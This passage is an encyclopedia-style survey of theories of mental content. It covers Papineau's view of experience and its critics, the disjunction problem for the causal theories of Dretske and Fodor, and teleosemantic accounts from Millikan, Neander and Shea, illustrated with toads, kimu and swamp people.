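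These examples count against anyone who thinks that some parts of an experience are literally bigger than others or to the left of them. But Pautz claims only that the experience *represents* spatial properties, and Papineau recognizes that the examples do not refute this. Papineau therefore replies that Pautz departs from common sense too, since Pautz also denies that roundness is literally in the experience and does not explain the kind of representing that connects the experience to roundness. This reply is only partly fair, because on Pautz's account a round thing at least appears to be present, which may be all that common sense requires.

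Pautz accepts, as a drawback of his position, that representing something in experience is not a physical relation, even though brain states guarantee that it holds. His reason is that a chance duplicate of a brain, like the one Papineau imagines in space, could have the orange experience. By the spatial claim, the duplicate's experience would involve roundness, though the duplicate had never interacted with anything round. Papineau thinks this position is coherent but explains nothing, and he would rather give up the spatial claim. Pautz replies that the spatial claim is more certain than any theory on which all properties are physical or functional.

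Papineau and Pautz disagree about how much weight to give what seems obvious. Papineau gives it very little, because he thinks a theory should explain the data and make metaphysical sense, whether or not it fits inherited beliefs. But he still has to explain why the spatial claim *seems* true. Pautz reads some of his remarks as suggesting that people confuse what causes the experience with what it consists in. Pautz doubts this, because if objects of various shapes regularly caused headaches, nobody would think those shapes were part of what it is to have the headaches.

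### A banana beside a lemon

Jackson (1975), in *On the Adverbial Analysis of Visual Experience*, raised the many-property problem for adverbialism. Suppose that Frank experiences a red square and a green circle, and later a red circle and a green square. On the face of it, the adverbialist has to say on both occasions that Frank experiences redly, squarely, greenly and circularly, and this doesn't specify which colour goes with which shape. D'Ambrosio (2019), in *A New Perceptual Adverbialism*, notes that most philosophers of perception now treat adverbialism as dead, and this problem is a large part of the reason.

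Adverbialists can use a single adverb and say that Frank first experiences "red-square-ly". But then they cannot explain why someone who experiences a red square must also experience red. If "red-square-ly" is really one simple word, "red" has no separate meaning within it, just as "car" has none within "carpet".

Byrne raises a similar problem for Papineau. Suppose someone sees a yellow banana next to a yellow lemon. She has the property yellow*, but she cannot have it twice. She also has the starred properties for being curved and being oval, but these do not explain how her experience represents two yellow things, one curved and one oval. In Byrne's view, Papineau's comparison with a television does not help, because a screen has several patches to bear the properties, whereas Papineau has only one person to bear them all.

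Papineau answers that she has a complex property, something like yellow\*-banana\*-next\*-to\*-yellow\*-lemon\*. The structure of the vehicle determines whether someone who experiences a thing as yellow and lemon-shaped must thereby experience something as yellow. The inference holds if the vehicle contains one repeatable element for yellow and another for lemon-shaped. He thinks this is likely here but may not be true of every experience. He adds that Byrne faces the same questions, since representing a yellow banana next to a yellow lemon is also a complex property of one person.

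Crane and Grzankowski agree that other theories have this problem too. A representationalist might say that experiencing something red and round involves experiencing something red because the content of the first entails the content of the second. But "there is something red" also entails "there is something red and 2 + 2 = 4", which nobody experiences. People also don't always have the same attitude to everything a content entails. Someone can hope that Henry and Craig come to a party together without hoping that Henry comes, because she would rather have neither of them than only one. So representationalists have to say which entailments matter in experience, and naive realists have to say why a perceiver is related to a ball's colour and not to its microscopic properties. Crane and Grzankowski conclude that the problem does not favour any theory, though they grant that representationalists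 start from a familiar relation, while the old adverbialist needs a separate unexplained fact for each connection.

Papineau does better than the old adverbialist because he can use the parts of the vehicle to explain the connections. But once the vehicle has parts, those parts could be the several items Byrne was asking for. Byrne mentions Pautz's suggestion that populations of neurons might have the starred properties. One population could then be yellow\* and curved\* and another yellow\* and oval\*. Mendelovici reports that Papineau allows for ways of describing experience that assign its properties to neural items rather than to people, so Papineau could adopt this suggestion without giving up much.

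### Knowing one's own experiences

Papineau thinks that people usually find out what experiences they are having by noticing what those experiences incline them to believe. Mendelovici sets out the steps for an experience as of a red triangle. The subject notices that an experience is leading her to a belief, and that she is inclined to accept that something is red and triangular. She concludes that her experience represents something red and triangular. So she identifies it by what it represents, even though on Papineau's view it could have represented something else.

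Mendelovici objects with an inverted-spectrum case in which two people live in the same surroundings. One has red* and the other green* when they look at ripe tomatoes, and the reverse when they look at grass. Each state represents whatever colour it usually goes with in that person, so both people believe that the tomatoes are red and conclude that they are having an experience of red. Their beliefs alone give neither of them any reason to think that she has red* rather than green*.

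This is awkward for Papineau because he criticized naive realists for accepting conscious differences that introspection cannot reveal. His reply to Mendelovici does not address the objection. She recommends that he drop this account of introspection and say instead that people are often directly aware of what their experiences are like. She thinks he could do this without changing the rest of his view. He already allows that people may need a more direct way of knowing about experiences that represent nothing. In a third review of *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, Fulkerson (2024) wishes he had discussed nausea, thirst and tiredness, which do not seem to present features of outside objects.

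### What the view gains and costs

Papineau can give the same account of perception, illusion and hallucination without saying that a hallucinator is aware of a non-existent ball or of yellowness in the abstract. He also claims support from the way colours resemble one another in experience. Because he does not tie content to phenomenal character, he can say that experiences represent biological kinds and even particular people. Two experiences could be exactly alike for their subjects and still represent different people, if each had the right links to a different person.

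Fulkerson agrees that experiences represent only contingently but thinks the comparison with words is misleading. Words get their meanings by convention, whereas sensory systems are ancient and complex, and their function seems to be to carry information about distant things. Evolution probably limits how they can do this, so the link between yellow* and yellow may be much harder to change than the meaning of a word. Papineau can accept this, since a contingent link can be very stable. Fulkerson also complains that Papineau says little about which physical properties of a person might make her experiences conscious. Representationalism became popular partly because physicalists hoped it would explain consciousness, and Papineau does not offer another explanation.

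Moran thinks the view is wrong about which properties hallucinations can make people aware of. He imagines someone who hallucinates a ripe lemon but lacks the links to the environment that would let him represent yellow or oval things. Moran finds it intuitive that the hallucination still puts this person in contact with yellow and oval, and it might even let him think about these properties for the first time. Papineau has to say that the person is aware only of yellow* and oval*, and does not yet know what the colour of a lemon is like.

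## Content from causes and information

Papineau appeals both to what causes an experience and to what people do because of it. A simpler theory would use causes alone. Perhaps experiences as of yellow balls are about yellow balls just because yellow balls cause them.

### Photographs, tiger prints and tree rings

Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper did much to start the modern discussion of causal theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, he contrasted them with theories that explain representation by resemblance. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, and a bad one might look like neither. It is still a photograph of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) makes a similar point about tigers. If one tiger left a set of prints, another tiger did not,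 however closely the two resemble each other.

Stampe also discussed tree rings, whose number represents the age of the tree because trees normally add one ring a year. Nobody has to interpret the rings for this to be so, which appeals to philosophers who want to explain original content without assuming any other content. But if smoke means fire in the sense in which the rings mean an age, then there is a fire, whereas people can think there is a fire when there isn't one. So a causal theorist has to explain how a kind of meaning that cannot be false gives rise to states that can be.

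### Dretske's definition

Fred Dretske tried to do this in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), using ideas from the mathematical theory of communication. Engineers use that theory to measure *amounts* of information. The throw of a fair die has six equally likely results, so it generates about 2.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 6). Dretske wanted to know *what* information a particular signal carries. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he defines this as follows:

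A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone.

Dretske defines the information a signal carries partly in terms of what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given its reading and what the receiver already knows, the probability that there is some is 1. Since knowledge already has content, Dretske had to remove the receiver's knowledge from the definition when he later used it in a theory of representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

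The probabilities must come from a lawful connection, not from coincidence. Suppose Dretske's room and someone else's are both at 72°F. His thermometer carries information only about his own room, because it would have given a different reading if his room had been colder, whatever the temperature in the other one.

Requiring a probability of 1 avoids problems that a lower threshold would cause. If 0.9 were enough, a signal might make it 0.91 probable that something is yellow and 0.91 probable that it is round. If these are independent, the probability that it is both is only about 0.83, so the signal would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Chains of signals would raise a similar problem. Dretske thinks that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He calls this the xerox principle, because a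 perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. If each link were only 0.91 reliable, the probability could fall below 0.9 over the whole chain even though every link met the threshold. Dretske also wants information to be good enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

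Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought Dretske was wrong to require a probability of 1, but did not think this mistake ruined the general plan. One worry is that no real instrument or sense organ is that reliable. Dretske replies that people always assess a signal against conditions they treat as fixed, which he calls channel conditions. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, but an engineer who reads the meter assumes that it hasn't. Similarly, a man watching a football game could, in a sense, be hallucinating all of it, but Dretske sets the probability of this at 0. He admits that the choice of what to treat as fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic.

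### Cows, and horses on dark nights

Suppose a farmer has an inner state, C, which seems to represent cows. Out of every 100 times that C occurs, a cow causes it 95 times, and a horse on a dark night causes it the other 5. Nothing else causes it. Suppose also that, before C occurs, the probability that there is a cow or a horse in front of her is 0.3. Once C has occurred:

- the probability of a cow is 0.95
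- the probability of a horse is 0.05
- the probability of a cow or a horse is 1

Only the last of these meets Dretske's definition. C carries the information that there is a cow or a horse (more exactly, a cow, or a horse on a dark night). It also carries less specific information, such as that there is an animal. If the content of C is the most specific information it carries, then C is true all 100 times and the farmer has never made a mistake. This is the disjunction problem, which came up earlier when a fox caused Joan's belief that there was a cat.

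Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would not solve the problem. C would then carry the information that there is a cow even when a horse causes it, which looks like misrepresentation. But C would still correlate better with "cow or horse" than with "cow", and Fodor observes that causal theorists tend to assume that a state represents whatever it correlates with best.

Stampe considered only normal conditions. He could say that a state C means "cow" because only cows cause it in normal light. Fodor asks why C should have the same content at night. Perhaps it means "cow" by day and "cow or horse" in the dark. He also doubats that any general method can separate what a state represents from the background conditions. The width of a coin in someone's pocket depends on both the air temperature and the person's body temperature. If either stays fixed, the width varies with the other, and nothing about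 the coin determines which one the width represents. The choice is easy for a thermometer only because a thermometer is for measuring temperature. Fodor concludes that normal conditions depend on purposes or functions, which teleosemantics tries to find in nature.

### Why a learning period does not help

Dretske himself proposed that content is fixed while a creature is learning. Suppose the farmer acquired C as a child, from a teacher who showed her cows at close range in good light. During her training, the probability of a cow, given C, was 1, so C came to mean cow. When a horse later causes C on a dark night, C already means cow, so its content is false.

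Fodor calls this proposal "ingenious but hopeless". There is no moment when people stop learning how to use a concept and begin to use it in earnest. The proposal also does not allow for errors in unlearned states, which may include some of those involved in seeing.

His main objection is that if a horse had walked past on a dark night during the training, it would have caused C too, since that is how the farmer's visual system works. So the training connected C with cows or horses, although no horse came by. Dretske cannot reply that only the actual training counts, because his notion of information depends on what would happen in other circumstances. By Fodor's account, Dretske accepts this elsewhere. He imagines a planet that has both water and its Twin Earth counterpart, and someone who learns the word "water" from samples of only one of them. Dretske says this person's word applies to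 both.

Dretske might say instead that the teacher would have corrected the child if she had called the horse a cow. That separates horses from cows, but only because the teacher intended the child to learn about cows. An intention itself has content, so the theory would no longer explain where content comes from.

Robert Rupert's best test theory (1999) counts only actual encounters, so it avoids the problem about what would have happened. It measures how often each kind of thing causes the state when the subject meets it, not how often the state has each kind of cause. If the farmer has met 100 cows and 500 horses, and state C occurred 95 times with the cows and 5 times with the horses, then cows cause C at a rate of 0.95 and horses at a rate of 0.01, so C means cow. The theory works well here, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the question "What animal goes 'oink,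 oink'?" might make a child think of pigs more reliably than pigs do. Rupert also restricts his theory to terms for natural kinds, so it would not explain how an experience represents something as round.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor published his own solution in 1987 and revised it in 1990. The idea is that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses do not depend on mistakes. For the farmer's state, the conditions are:

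1. It is a law that cows cause C.
2. If things other than cows actually cause C, their causing it depends on cows causing it, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, not between earlier and later events.

If all three hold, C means cow. Horses cause C only because the farmer mistakes them for cows, so if cows stopped causing C, horses would stop too. But if she bought a better torch and horses stopped causing C, cows would still cause it. So the 5 times horses caused C are errors. The conditions do not depend on how often each animal causes C, so the result would be the same if horses caused it 95 times and cows 5 times.

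The last condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dog. The bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivating does not mean food.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a microelectrode or a dose of a drug could probably produce C whether or not cows did. Its effect would not depend on cows, so the second condition would fail and C would mean nothing. The word "actually" partly protects Fodor's theory by limiting the condition to things that do cause C, since most people never have an electrode in their brains. But it would be strange if a surgeon could deprive a patient of the concept of a cow by stimulating the right neurons once.

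The theory also has trouble with things people cannot tell apart. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once could not distinguish them and called both "jade". If jadeite had stopped causing the thought of jade, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa. Since the dependence runs both ways, on this theory the thought means neither jadeite nor nephrite, and a similar argument shows that it does not mean jade either. Mariano adds in *Double Disjunctivitis* that one property can have lawful connections to several symbols, which creates a further disjunction problem.

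The most serious objection is that nobody has explained why the dependence should hold. C is presumably some pattern of firing neurons. Suppose a horse in the dark causes that pattern because of its large four-legged outline. Then horses would still cause C if cows changed shape and stopped causing it, so the horses' effect would not depend on the cows. Replying that C means cow and that the farmer takes the horse for a cow would explain the dependence by C's content, which is what Fodor wanted the dependence to explain. He could insist that the dependence holds whatever explains it, but that gives a doubter no reason to believe in it.

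Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the disjunction problem. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan writes that no theory based on information or biological function picks out content as precise as people take mental content to be. The post itself says that these theories still made important progress.

### How far out the content reaches

When someone sees a yellow ball, reflected light, the retinal image and activity in the early visual areas all come between the ball and the experience of it. In ordinary conditions, they all vary together with the ball, so by Dretske's xerox principle the experience carries information about all of them. This raises the question of why the experience is about the ball and not the light or the retinal image.

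If the experience is about whatever it correlates with best, causes nearer to it in the chain are better candidates than the ball. The ball causes the experience only by way of the retina, but a good hologram could produce the same retinal image, and so the same experience, without a ball. Requiring normal conditions does not help, because in good light the ball and the image are both there.

Fodor's theory seems to give the wrong answer about what an experience of a yellow ball represents. Suppose, unrealistically, that yellow balls always produce the same retinal image. If that image stopped causing the experience, the balls would stop causing it too. But if someone painted all the yellow balls blue, the balls would stop causing the experience, while the image could still cause it. The balls' effect depends on the image's effect, and not the other way round, so the theory implies that the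 experience represents the image.

A ball produces many different images in the eye as it rolls away or passes into shade, but it goes on looking yellow and round. Suppose there are four such images, each preceding a quarter of the experiences. Given the experience, the probability of any particular image is 0.25, while the probability of a ball is 1. On Dretske's definition, the experience then carries information about the ball and not about any single image. In *Sensation and Perception* (1981), an excerpt from his book, Dretske mentions that the mechanisms of perceptual constancy help to determine what people see. But the probability that one of the four images occurred is also 1, so the experience could still represent "image one, two, three or four", and the disjunction problem arises again for images in the eye. Fodor's theory has a worse problem. If there are many images and each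 can cause the experience without the others, there may be no single law on which all the other laws depend, and then his theory gives the experience no content.

### Experience as a carrier of information

Dretske identifies an experience with a structure that carries information in what he calls analog form, meaning that the structure also carries more specific information about the same thing. Someone can write that a yellow ball is between a red ball and a blue one without indicating whether the red or the blue ball is on the left, but a picture has to show this. Dretske compares experience to the pointer of a speedometer, and belief to the tone from a connected device that sounds one of four tones depending on the speed. At 43 miles an hour, the pointer shows the exact speed, while the tone indicates only that the speed is between 25 and 49.

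Dretske supports this with George Sperling's 1960 experiments. Sperling showed people nine or more letters for 50 milliseconds. They could identify only three or four, but a marker shown 150 milliseconds after the letters disappeared affected which ones. Information about most of the letters must therefore still have been in the visual system. Dretske concludes that it was in the experience, but this requires a further assumption, since the visual system might hold information that the person does not experience.

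A speedometer presumably has no experiences. For Dretske, a sensory state differs from a speedometer's reading because it makes its information available to a system that can form beliefs. His explanation does not appeal to what it is like to be in the state. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel likewise points out that tracking theories in general give consciousness no essential part in explaining intentionality.

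On a purely causal theory, the link between an experience and what it represents is contingent. If a surgeon rewired someone's visual system so that blue balls caused the state that yellow balls now cause, that state would carry information about blue. If phenomenal character depends only on the brain, blue balls could still look yellow to this person. The experiences of the brain in a vat would carry information about the computer. As soon as the swamp person opened its eyes, its experience would carry information about yellow balls, since the same laws would connect the two. On Dretske's learning theory, however, that experience would have no content, because the swamp person has never learned anything.

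Horgan and Tienson argue against any theory that makes causal links necessary for content. They claim that phenomenal character alone determines some content, and that this character depends only on what is inside the subject, so some content must depend only on that too. A causal theorist can accept this by claiming only that causal links are *sufficient* for content, which is how Stampe, Dretske and Fodor all state their theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the theory then leaves open whether the ball experience gets its content from the ball or from its phenomenal character.

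Mendelovici has raised another difficulty, about errors that people make every time. Someone might represent objects as having an intrinsic weight that would stay the same anywhere. Nothing has this property, and the person wrongly expects a boulder to be just as hard to lift on the moon. But the same sorts of objects always cause the representation, so if it meant whatever regularly causes it, it would be accurate, and the person's mistake would be hard to explain. Colour experience could be wrong every time in the same way if nothing outside the mind has the yellow that the ball seems to have, even though the ball's surface reliably causes the experience.

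## Content from biological function and learning

Teleosemantics uses functions to explain how a mental state can be false. A heart that has stopped pumping blood still has the function of pumping it, and a mental state can likewise fail to do what it is for. Causes alone don't set a standard that a state could fail to meet, which is why causal theorists find it hard to explain how anything that causes a state could cause it in error.

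### What a trait is for

Most defenders of teleosemantics hold a selected-effect theory of function, on which a trait's function is to do whatever led selection to favour it. The function of hearts is to pump blood because doing so helped past animals survive and reproduce. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this is not one of their functions because the noise did not help animals leave more offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joe, whose pineal gland is too damaged to secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, because selection favoured pineal glands for doing so.

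The history that gives a trait its function can be recent. Penguins descend from birds that flew, but flight is no longer a function of their forelimbs. Papineau also counts learning as a kind of selection, so selection need not take generations. If a pigeon keeps pressing a bar because this has brought it food, the pressing has the function of getting food. Such functions are historical facts and do not depend on anyone's intentions.

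Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state cannot indicate food when there is none, but it can still have the function of indicating food. The proposal leaves open how to tell what a state has the function of indicating, and defenders of teleosemantics disagree about that.

### What makes a toad snap

Philosophers usually test these theories on frogs and toads, which snap at small, dark, moving things. Biologists have studied this behaviour in toads by moving black stripes across a plain white background, always at the same speed and distance, and measuring how actively the toads tried to catch them. Toads responded more to longer stripes, up to a limit, when the stripes moved lengthwise, as a worm does, but less to longer stripes when they moved broadside on. Adding upright pieces to a horizontal stripe also reduced the response. The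 toads treated large, compact moving shapes as predators and usually ignored things that kept still. The direction in which a stripe crossed a toad's field of view made no difference, so the toads were responding to the stripe's shape relative to its direction of movement.

In the 1950s, researchers suggested that one type of cell in the frog's retina was a "bug detector". Later work showed that no type of retinal cell in frogs or toads responds only to prey, so the brain has to combine signals from several types. Some cells in the toad's optic tectum, which is part of the midbrain, respond best to small things that are longest in the direction they are moving. Their activity is therefore a better candidate for the state that represents prey. When experimenters damaged a neighbouring area that inhibits these cells, the cells began to respond to large moving things, and the toads became much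 less selective about what they tried to catch. The toads even snapped when only their own movement had shifted the image on the retina.

A toad will try to catch a strip of cardboard, so its visual system does not detect nutritional value. But selection favoured that visual system because the things that triggered it were often food. Theories of content differ over which of these two facts determines what the visual system represents.

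### Food or a small, dark, moving thing

Ruth Millikan holds that a representation always stands between a system that produces it and a system that uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. In the past, diving helped them only when danger was nearby, so the splash represents danger at that place and time. It would still represent danger if most splashes were false alarms, because splashes only had to coincide with danger often enough for diving to be worthwhile. Millikan therefore does not need Dretske's requirement that a signal make something certain.

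The toad's visual system produces the state, and its mechanisms for catching prey use it. The function of these mechanisms is to feed the toad. To find the content, Millikan looks at the past occasions when snapping helped the toad's ancestors and asks what the state had to correspond to for snapping to help in the usual way. The answer is food, so the state represents that there is food at a certain place. A toad that snaps at cardboard is therefore making a mistake.

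Karen Neander starts from the system that produces the state. On her view, a visual system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states. Selection can favour a system for responding to something only if systems of that type did respond to it, and toads' visual systems responded to shape and movement, never to nutritional value. She concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving, so a toad that snaps at cardboard sees the cardboard correctly. A toad would still misrepresent an experimenter's hand if brain damage made it snap at the hand. But if a toad has often taken mealworms from someone's hand and has come to treat the moving hand as prey, learning might have given its state a new function, in which case it would not be clear that the toad was making a visual error.

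Neander argues that her answer fits the science of vision better than Millikan's does. Scientists usually explain vision as representing the surface features of things first, and then the features that matter for survival. On Millikan's theory, the toad's visual state represents food without first representing any surface feature.

Paul Pietroski argued against Millikan with the example of the kimu, imaginary creatures that are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason selection favours the mutation. On Millikan's theory, the state represents that a place is free of snorf. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would eagerly walk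 into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. On Neander's theory, the state represents red.

Millikan accepts this result about the kimu and says that what a state represents need not be what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could not represent which direction its food is in, since it cannot see that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price adds that a desire to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than a desire to see something red. But wanting to see something red is reason enough and, unlike the desire to avoid snorf, it explains why the kimu would go to the flag. If red things look to kimu as they do to people, Millikan's theory also separates what the state represents from how things look. Papineau can accept this separation more easily than a representationalist can.

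Another objection is that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. Snapping at a fly did not help a toad if the fly was infected or if a crow was standing nearby. So the toad's visual state might seem to represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that a visual system could have the function of producing states with such specific content only if something reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. This answer brings her closer to Neander, because it limits content by what the senses can pick up.

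### Actions that succeed

In his 1993 chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau starts with desires and says that a desire is for the result that made selection or learning favour it. Beliefs have no results of their own to be selected for. They help to cause actions that satisfy a desire only if the world is a certain way, and a belief represents the world as being that way. Suppose someone wants to kick a ball and one of her inner states sends her across the lawn. Her action will satisfy her desire if there is a ball there, so the state represents that there is one.

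Papineau argues that a belief can represent something even if one of its purposes can be served when it is false. Natural selection may have disposed people to believe before a battle that they will not be injured, so that they do not flinch. Since the belief would serve this purpose whether or not they will be injured, it might seem not to represent that they will not be. Papineau distinguishes this special purpose, which bypasses people's desires, from the belief's normal purpose, which is to help satisfy those desires and requires the belief to be true. He imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unhurt than win. If someone persuades Cuthbert that he is safe, he will fight, but he will get what he wants only if he really is safe.

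Actions usually depend on many beliefs at once. Someone who goes to the fridge for food has beliefs about what is inside, where the fridge is, where she is and what she can do. Papineau therefore applies his rule to whole sets of beliefs and finds the content of one belief by comparing the sets it belongs to. Even then, true beliefs do not guarantee success, because the action also depends on things like gravity and oxygen, about which she may have no beliefs. Philosophers have not agreed on how Papineau should allow for this.

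Toads presumably do not have beliefs and desires of this kind. In 1998, Papineau thought the states of such creatures had no determinate content. In 2016, he proposed a more general theory, on which a state produces behaviour with a specific function and represents whatever condition ensures that the behaviour will fulfil that function. If the function of snapping is to get food, this theory's answer for the toad is close to Millikan's.

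### Explaining success

To explain how a human, an animal or an artificial system performs a task, scientists often posit inner states that represent other things (Martínez, 2025, *Mental Representation*). Shea (2018) builds a theory of content on this practice in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, but he limits the theory to states that are not conscious and are not beliefs or desires.

The theory begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces reliably, in response to different inputs and in a range of conditions, and that something in its history has stabilized. Natural selection may have favoured the outcome, learning from feedback may have reinforced it, or the outcome may have helped keep the individual organism alive. For example, if a child learns to clap because a parent smiles when she does, her clapping has the function of making the parent smile, whatever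 her evolutionary history. Shea also allows functions that come from deliberate design, but these depend on the designer's mental states and so cannot explain original content.

The inner states must also stand in relations to the world that the system can exploit, such as correlation. A state F of one thing carries information about a state G of another if P(G given F) differs from P(G). For example, if 10% of the moving things near a toad are food, but 70% of those that cause a certain state in the toad are food, that state carries information about food. The correlation must also hold for a single reason across the cases in which the animal relies on it. Shea imagines a shade of green that indicates harmful bacteria on meat and, by coincidence, a toxin in leaves. Someone who falls ill after eating green meat and then avoids green leaves avoids the toxin by luck.

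A state that carries information usually carries a lot of it, and only some of that information is content. Shea selects the correlations that directly explain how the system performs its tasks, without relying on any further correlation. Certain cells in the frog's retina correlate with little black things. This helps explain how frogs feed, but only because little black things tend to be nutritious flying objects. The cells' correlation with nutritious flying objects explains feeding directly, so those objects are what the cells represent. Shea's answer is close to Millikan's, but his account does not require one part of the animal to use what another part produces. That division can be hard to find in a brain with many connections.

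Shea uses a simple machine to show how such content explains behaviour. The machine moves along a line and stops at a charging point, T. One register, r, varies with the machine's position, and another, t, holds a value that matches T. The machine computes the difference δ = t − r and drives its wheels until δ is 0. Suppose T is 10 units along the line and the machine starts at 4. Then δ is 6, and the machine moves towards T. If a fault makes r read 2 units too high, δ reaches 0 at position 8, and the machine stops short of the charger. Correct representation of the machine's position by r helps to explain how the machine reaches the charger, and misrepresentation explains why it does not.

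The other relation Shea discusses is structural correspondence, in which relations among a system's inner states mirror relations among things outside the system. On a road map, the distances between dots mirror the distances between towns. Almost any two sets of things mirror each other in some way, so structural correspondence alone cannot be enough for content. Like correlation, it must also help explain how the system performs its tasks.

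Some critics think these conditions are still too easy to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory seems to imply that many plants and bacteria have representations. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet the requirement of responding to different inputs, but one that also closes them when the light changes meets it. Frances Egan objects instead that content in Shea's theory is only a useful aid to scientists. Shea replies that content depends on which correlations figure in causal explanations, and that these are objective. People can choose whether to mention content in their explanations, but their choice does not affect what a state represents.

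### How precise the content is and how far it reaches

Selection usually favours a trait for a series of effects. In Neander's example, a change in the shape of antelopes' haemoglobin lets them take up more oxygen, so they can live on higher ground with richer pasture, which makes them healthier and lets them have more young. Selection favours the change for all these effects. Similarly, it favoured the toad's visual system for responding to certain shapes, for helping the toad catch things with those shapes, and for feeding the toad. Functions alone therefore do not decide whether the system represents shape or food. Millikan and Neander each get a single answer by adding a rule about which part of the series fixes content, but people who do not already share their aims may find it hard to choose between the rules.

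Others have tried to avoid the choice. Nicholas Agar includes all the relevant properties, so that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving frog food. In 2013, Manolo Martínez proposed that the content is the natural kind that explains why these properties go together, which is roughly a fly. Daniel Dennett thinks there may be no single right answer and that this does no harm. Karl Bergman agrees about the frog. He compares the indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and thinks it does not spread to human beliefs.

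Neander's and Millikan's theories may agree about human vision, though they disagree about toads. For the person looking at the ball on the lawn, Neander's theory gives roughly the content that something is yellow and round, because the human visual system responds to colour and shape. Millikan's theory would imply that a state caused by yellow things represents ripe fruit if such states had been useful only for finding ripe fruit to eat. But people use colour for many purposes, such as following a moving animal or finding a dropped tool. Perhaps all that the successful uses had in common was that something yellow was there, in which case Millikan's theory would give the same answer as Neander's.

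Functions also help to explain why the experience is about the ball and not about the light or the image on the retina. On Millikan's theory, what the experience is about depends on what its user needs. A toad cannot feed on light or retinal images, and a person cannot kick them. Shea's requirement that outcomes be reliable also helps. A person can reach the ball from many starting points and receives different light at each, so the ball's position explains her success more simply than a long list of patterns of light.

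Neander needs an extra condition because a visual system with the function of responding to prey must also have the function of responding to the light from the prey. She points out that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the prey, not the other way round, so by her condition the content is the prey. Some critics doubt that this condition fits the rest of her theory. Schulte thinks that it fits but gives the wrong contents in some imaginary cases and arguably in actual ones, such as smell. If selection favoured an animal's response to an odour as a means of responding to the fruit that gives it off, the condition makes the fruit the content, although smelling something may present only an odour.

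Neander also says that a property can be part of the content of a perceptual state only if it helps to cause the state. Todd Ganson objects that the visual system works out distances from some cues that correlate with distance without being caused by it. E. J. Green argues that the requirement gives an odd result for movement. A person watching a ball roll across the lawn seems to see one thing move, but Green says that on Neander's theory her visual state would represent only that something is in one place, then that something is in the next, and so on.

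Dretske used learning to explain how a state can represent a distant thing rather than the nearer causes through which it is detected. Even if his magnetic bacteria could also use light to detect low oxygen, their state might represent only "magnetic north or reduced light". He therefore required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same distant thing, so that no fixed list of nearer causes could be the content. But this seems to exclude innate perceptual states, and Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement.

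### Contents with no past

Selection works on what has already happened, yet people think about next year, democracy and quarks. John may want to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, though nobody has wanted this before. Papineau could reply that selection and learning give content to simpler beliefs and desires, and hence to the concepts in them, which people can then combine in new ways. Nobody has yet worked out this reply in enough detail to show that it succeeds.

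New *perceptual* contents are easier to explain. A honeybee dances to show other bees where nectar is, and the length and direction of part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of the flowers. Millikan thinks the rule connecting dances with places is the part of the bees' history that matters, so a dance can represent a place no bee has visited. Similarly, a person may see a ball at an angle and distance at which nobody has seen one before, as long as the same rule applies.

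Millikan also holds that a new state can get its function from the mechanism that produced it. An octopus has mechanisms whose function is to hide it by changing the pattern on its skin. Even a pattern that has never occurred before has the function of hiding the octopus against the background it is on. In the same way, if people have a mechanism for learning to recognize faces, a state it produces can have the function of recognizing one new person.

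None of this helps much with Mendelovici's example of intrinsic weight. Teleosemantics allows a state to be false most of the time, provided it was true on the occasions that made it useful. But nothing has ever had an intrinsic weight, so no ancestor can have benefited from representing it correctly. If people represent it, they must have built the idea from simpler representations that were sometimes true. The same would apply to the yellow the ball seems to have, if nothing has ever been yellow in that way. But it is harder to believe that the idea of a colour was built like this, because a colour does not seem to be made of simpler parts.

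### A duplicate without a history

Because the swamp person has no history, none of its parts has a selected-effect function. According to most versions of teleosemantics, its inner states therefore have no content when it first appears. It might fool its double's family, but it would have no beliefs about them. Many people find this very hard to accept. They also tend to think that the swamp person would have experiences, and if something looks red to the swamp person, then the swamp person seems to represent something as red.

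Neander thinks that the appearance of design misleads people about the swamp person. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so people get used to inferring functions from structure. They wrongly infer that the swamp person's eyes have functions, and then infer in a similar way that its brain states have content. Neander and Millikan also compare content with water. In 1700, people could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, although such a thing is impossible. A swamp person with thoughts may be impossible in the same way. Inner structure makes something water, whereas these philosophers hold that content depends on history. Other biological categories also depend on history. A perfect copy of someone's daughter that came into existence by chance would not be that person's offspring. These comparisons show only that the common judgement about the swamp person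 could be wrong.

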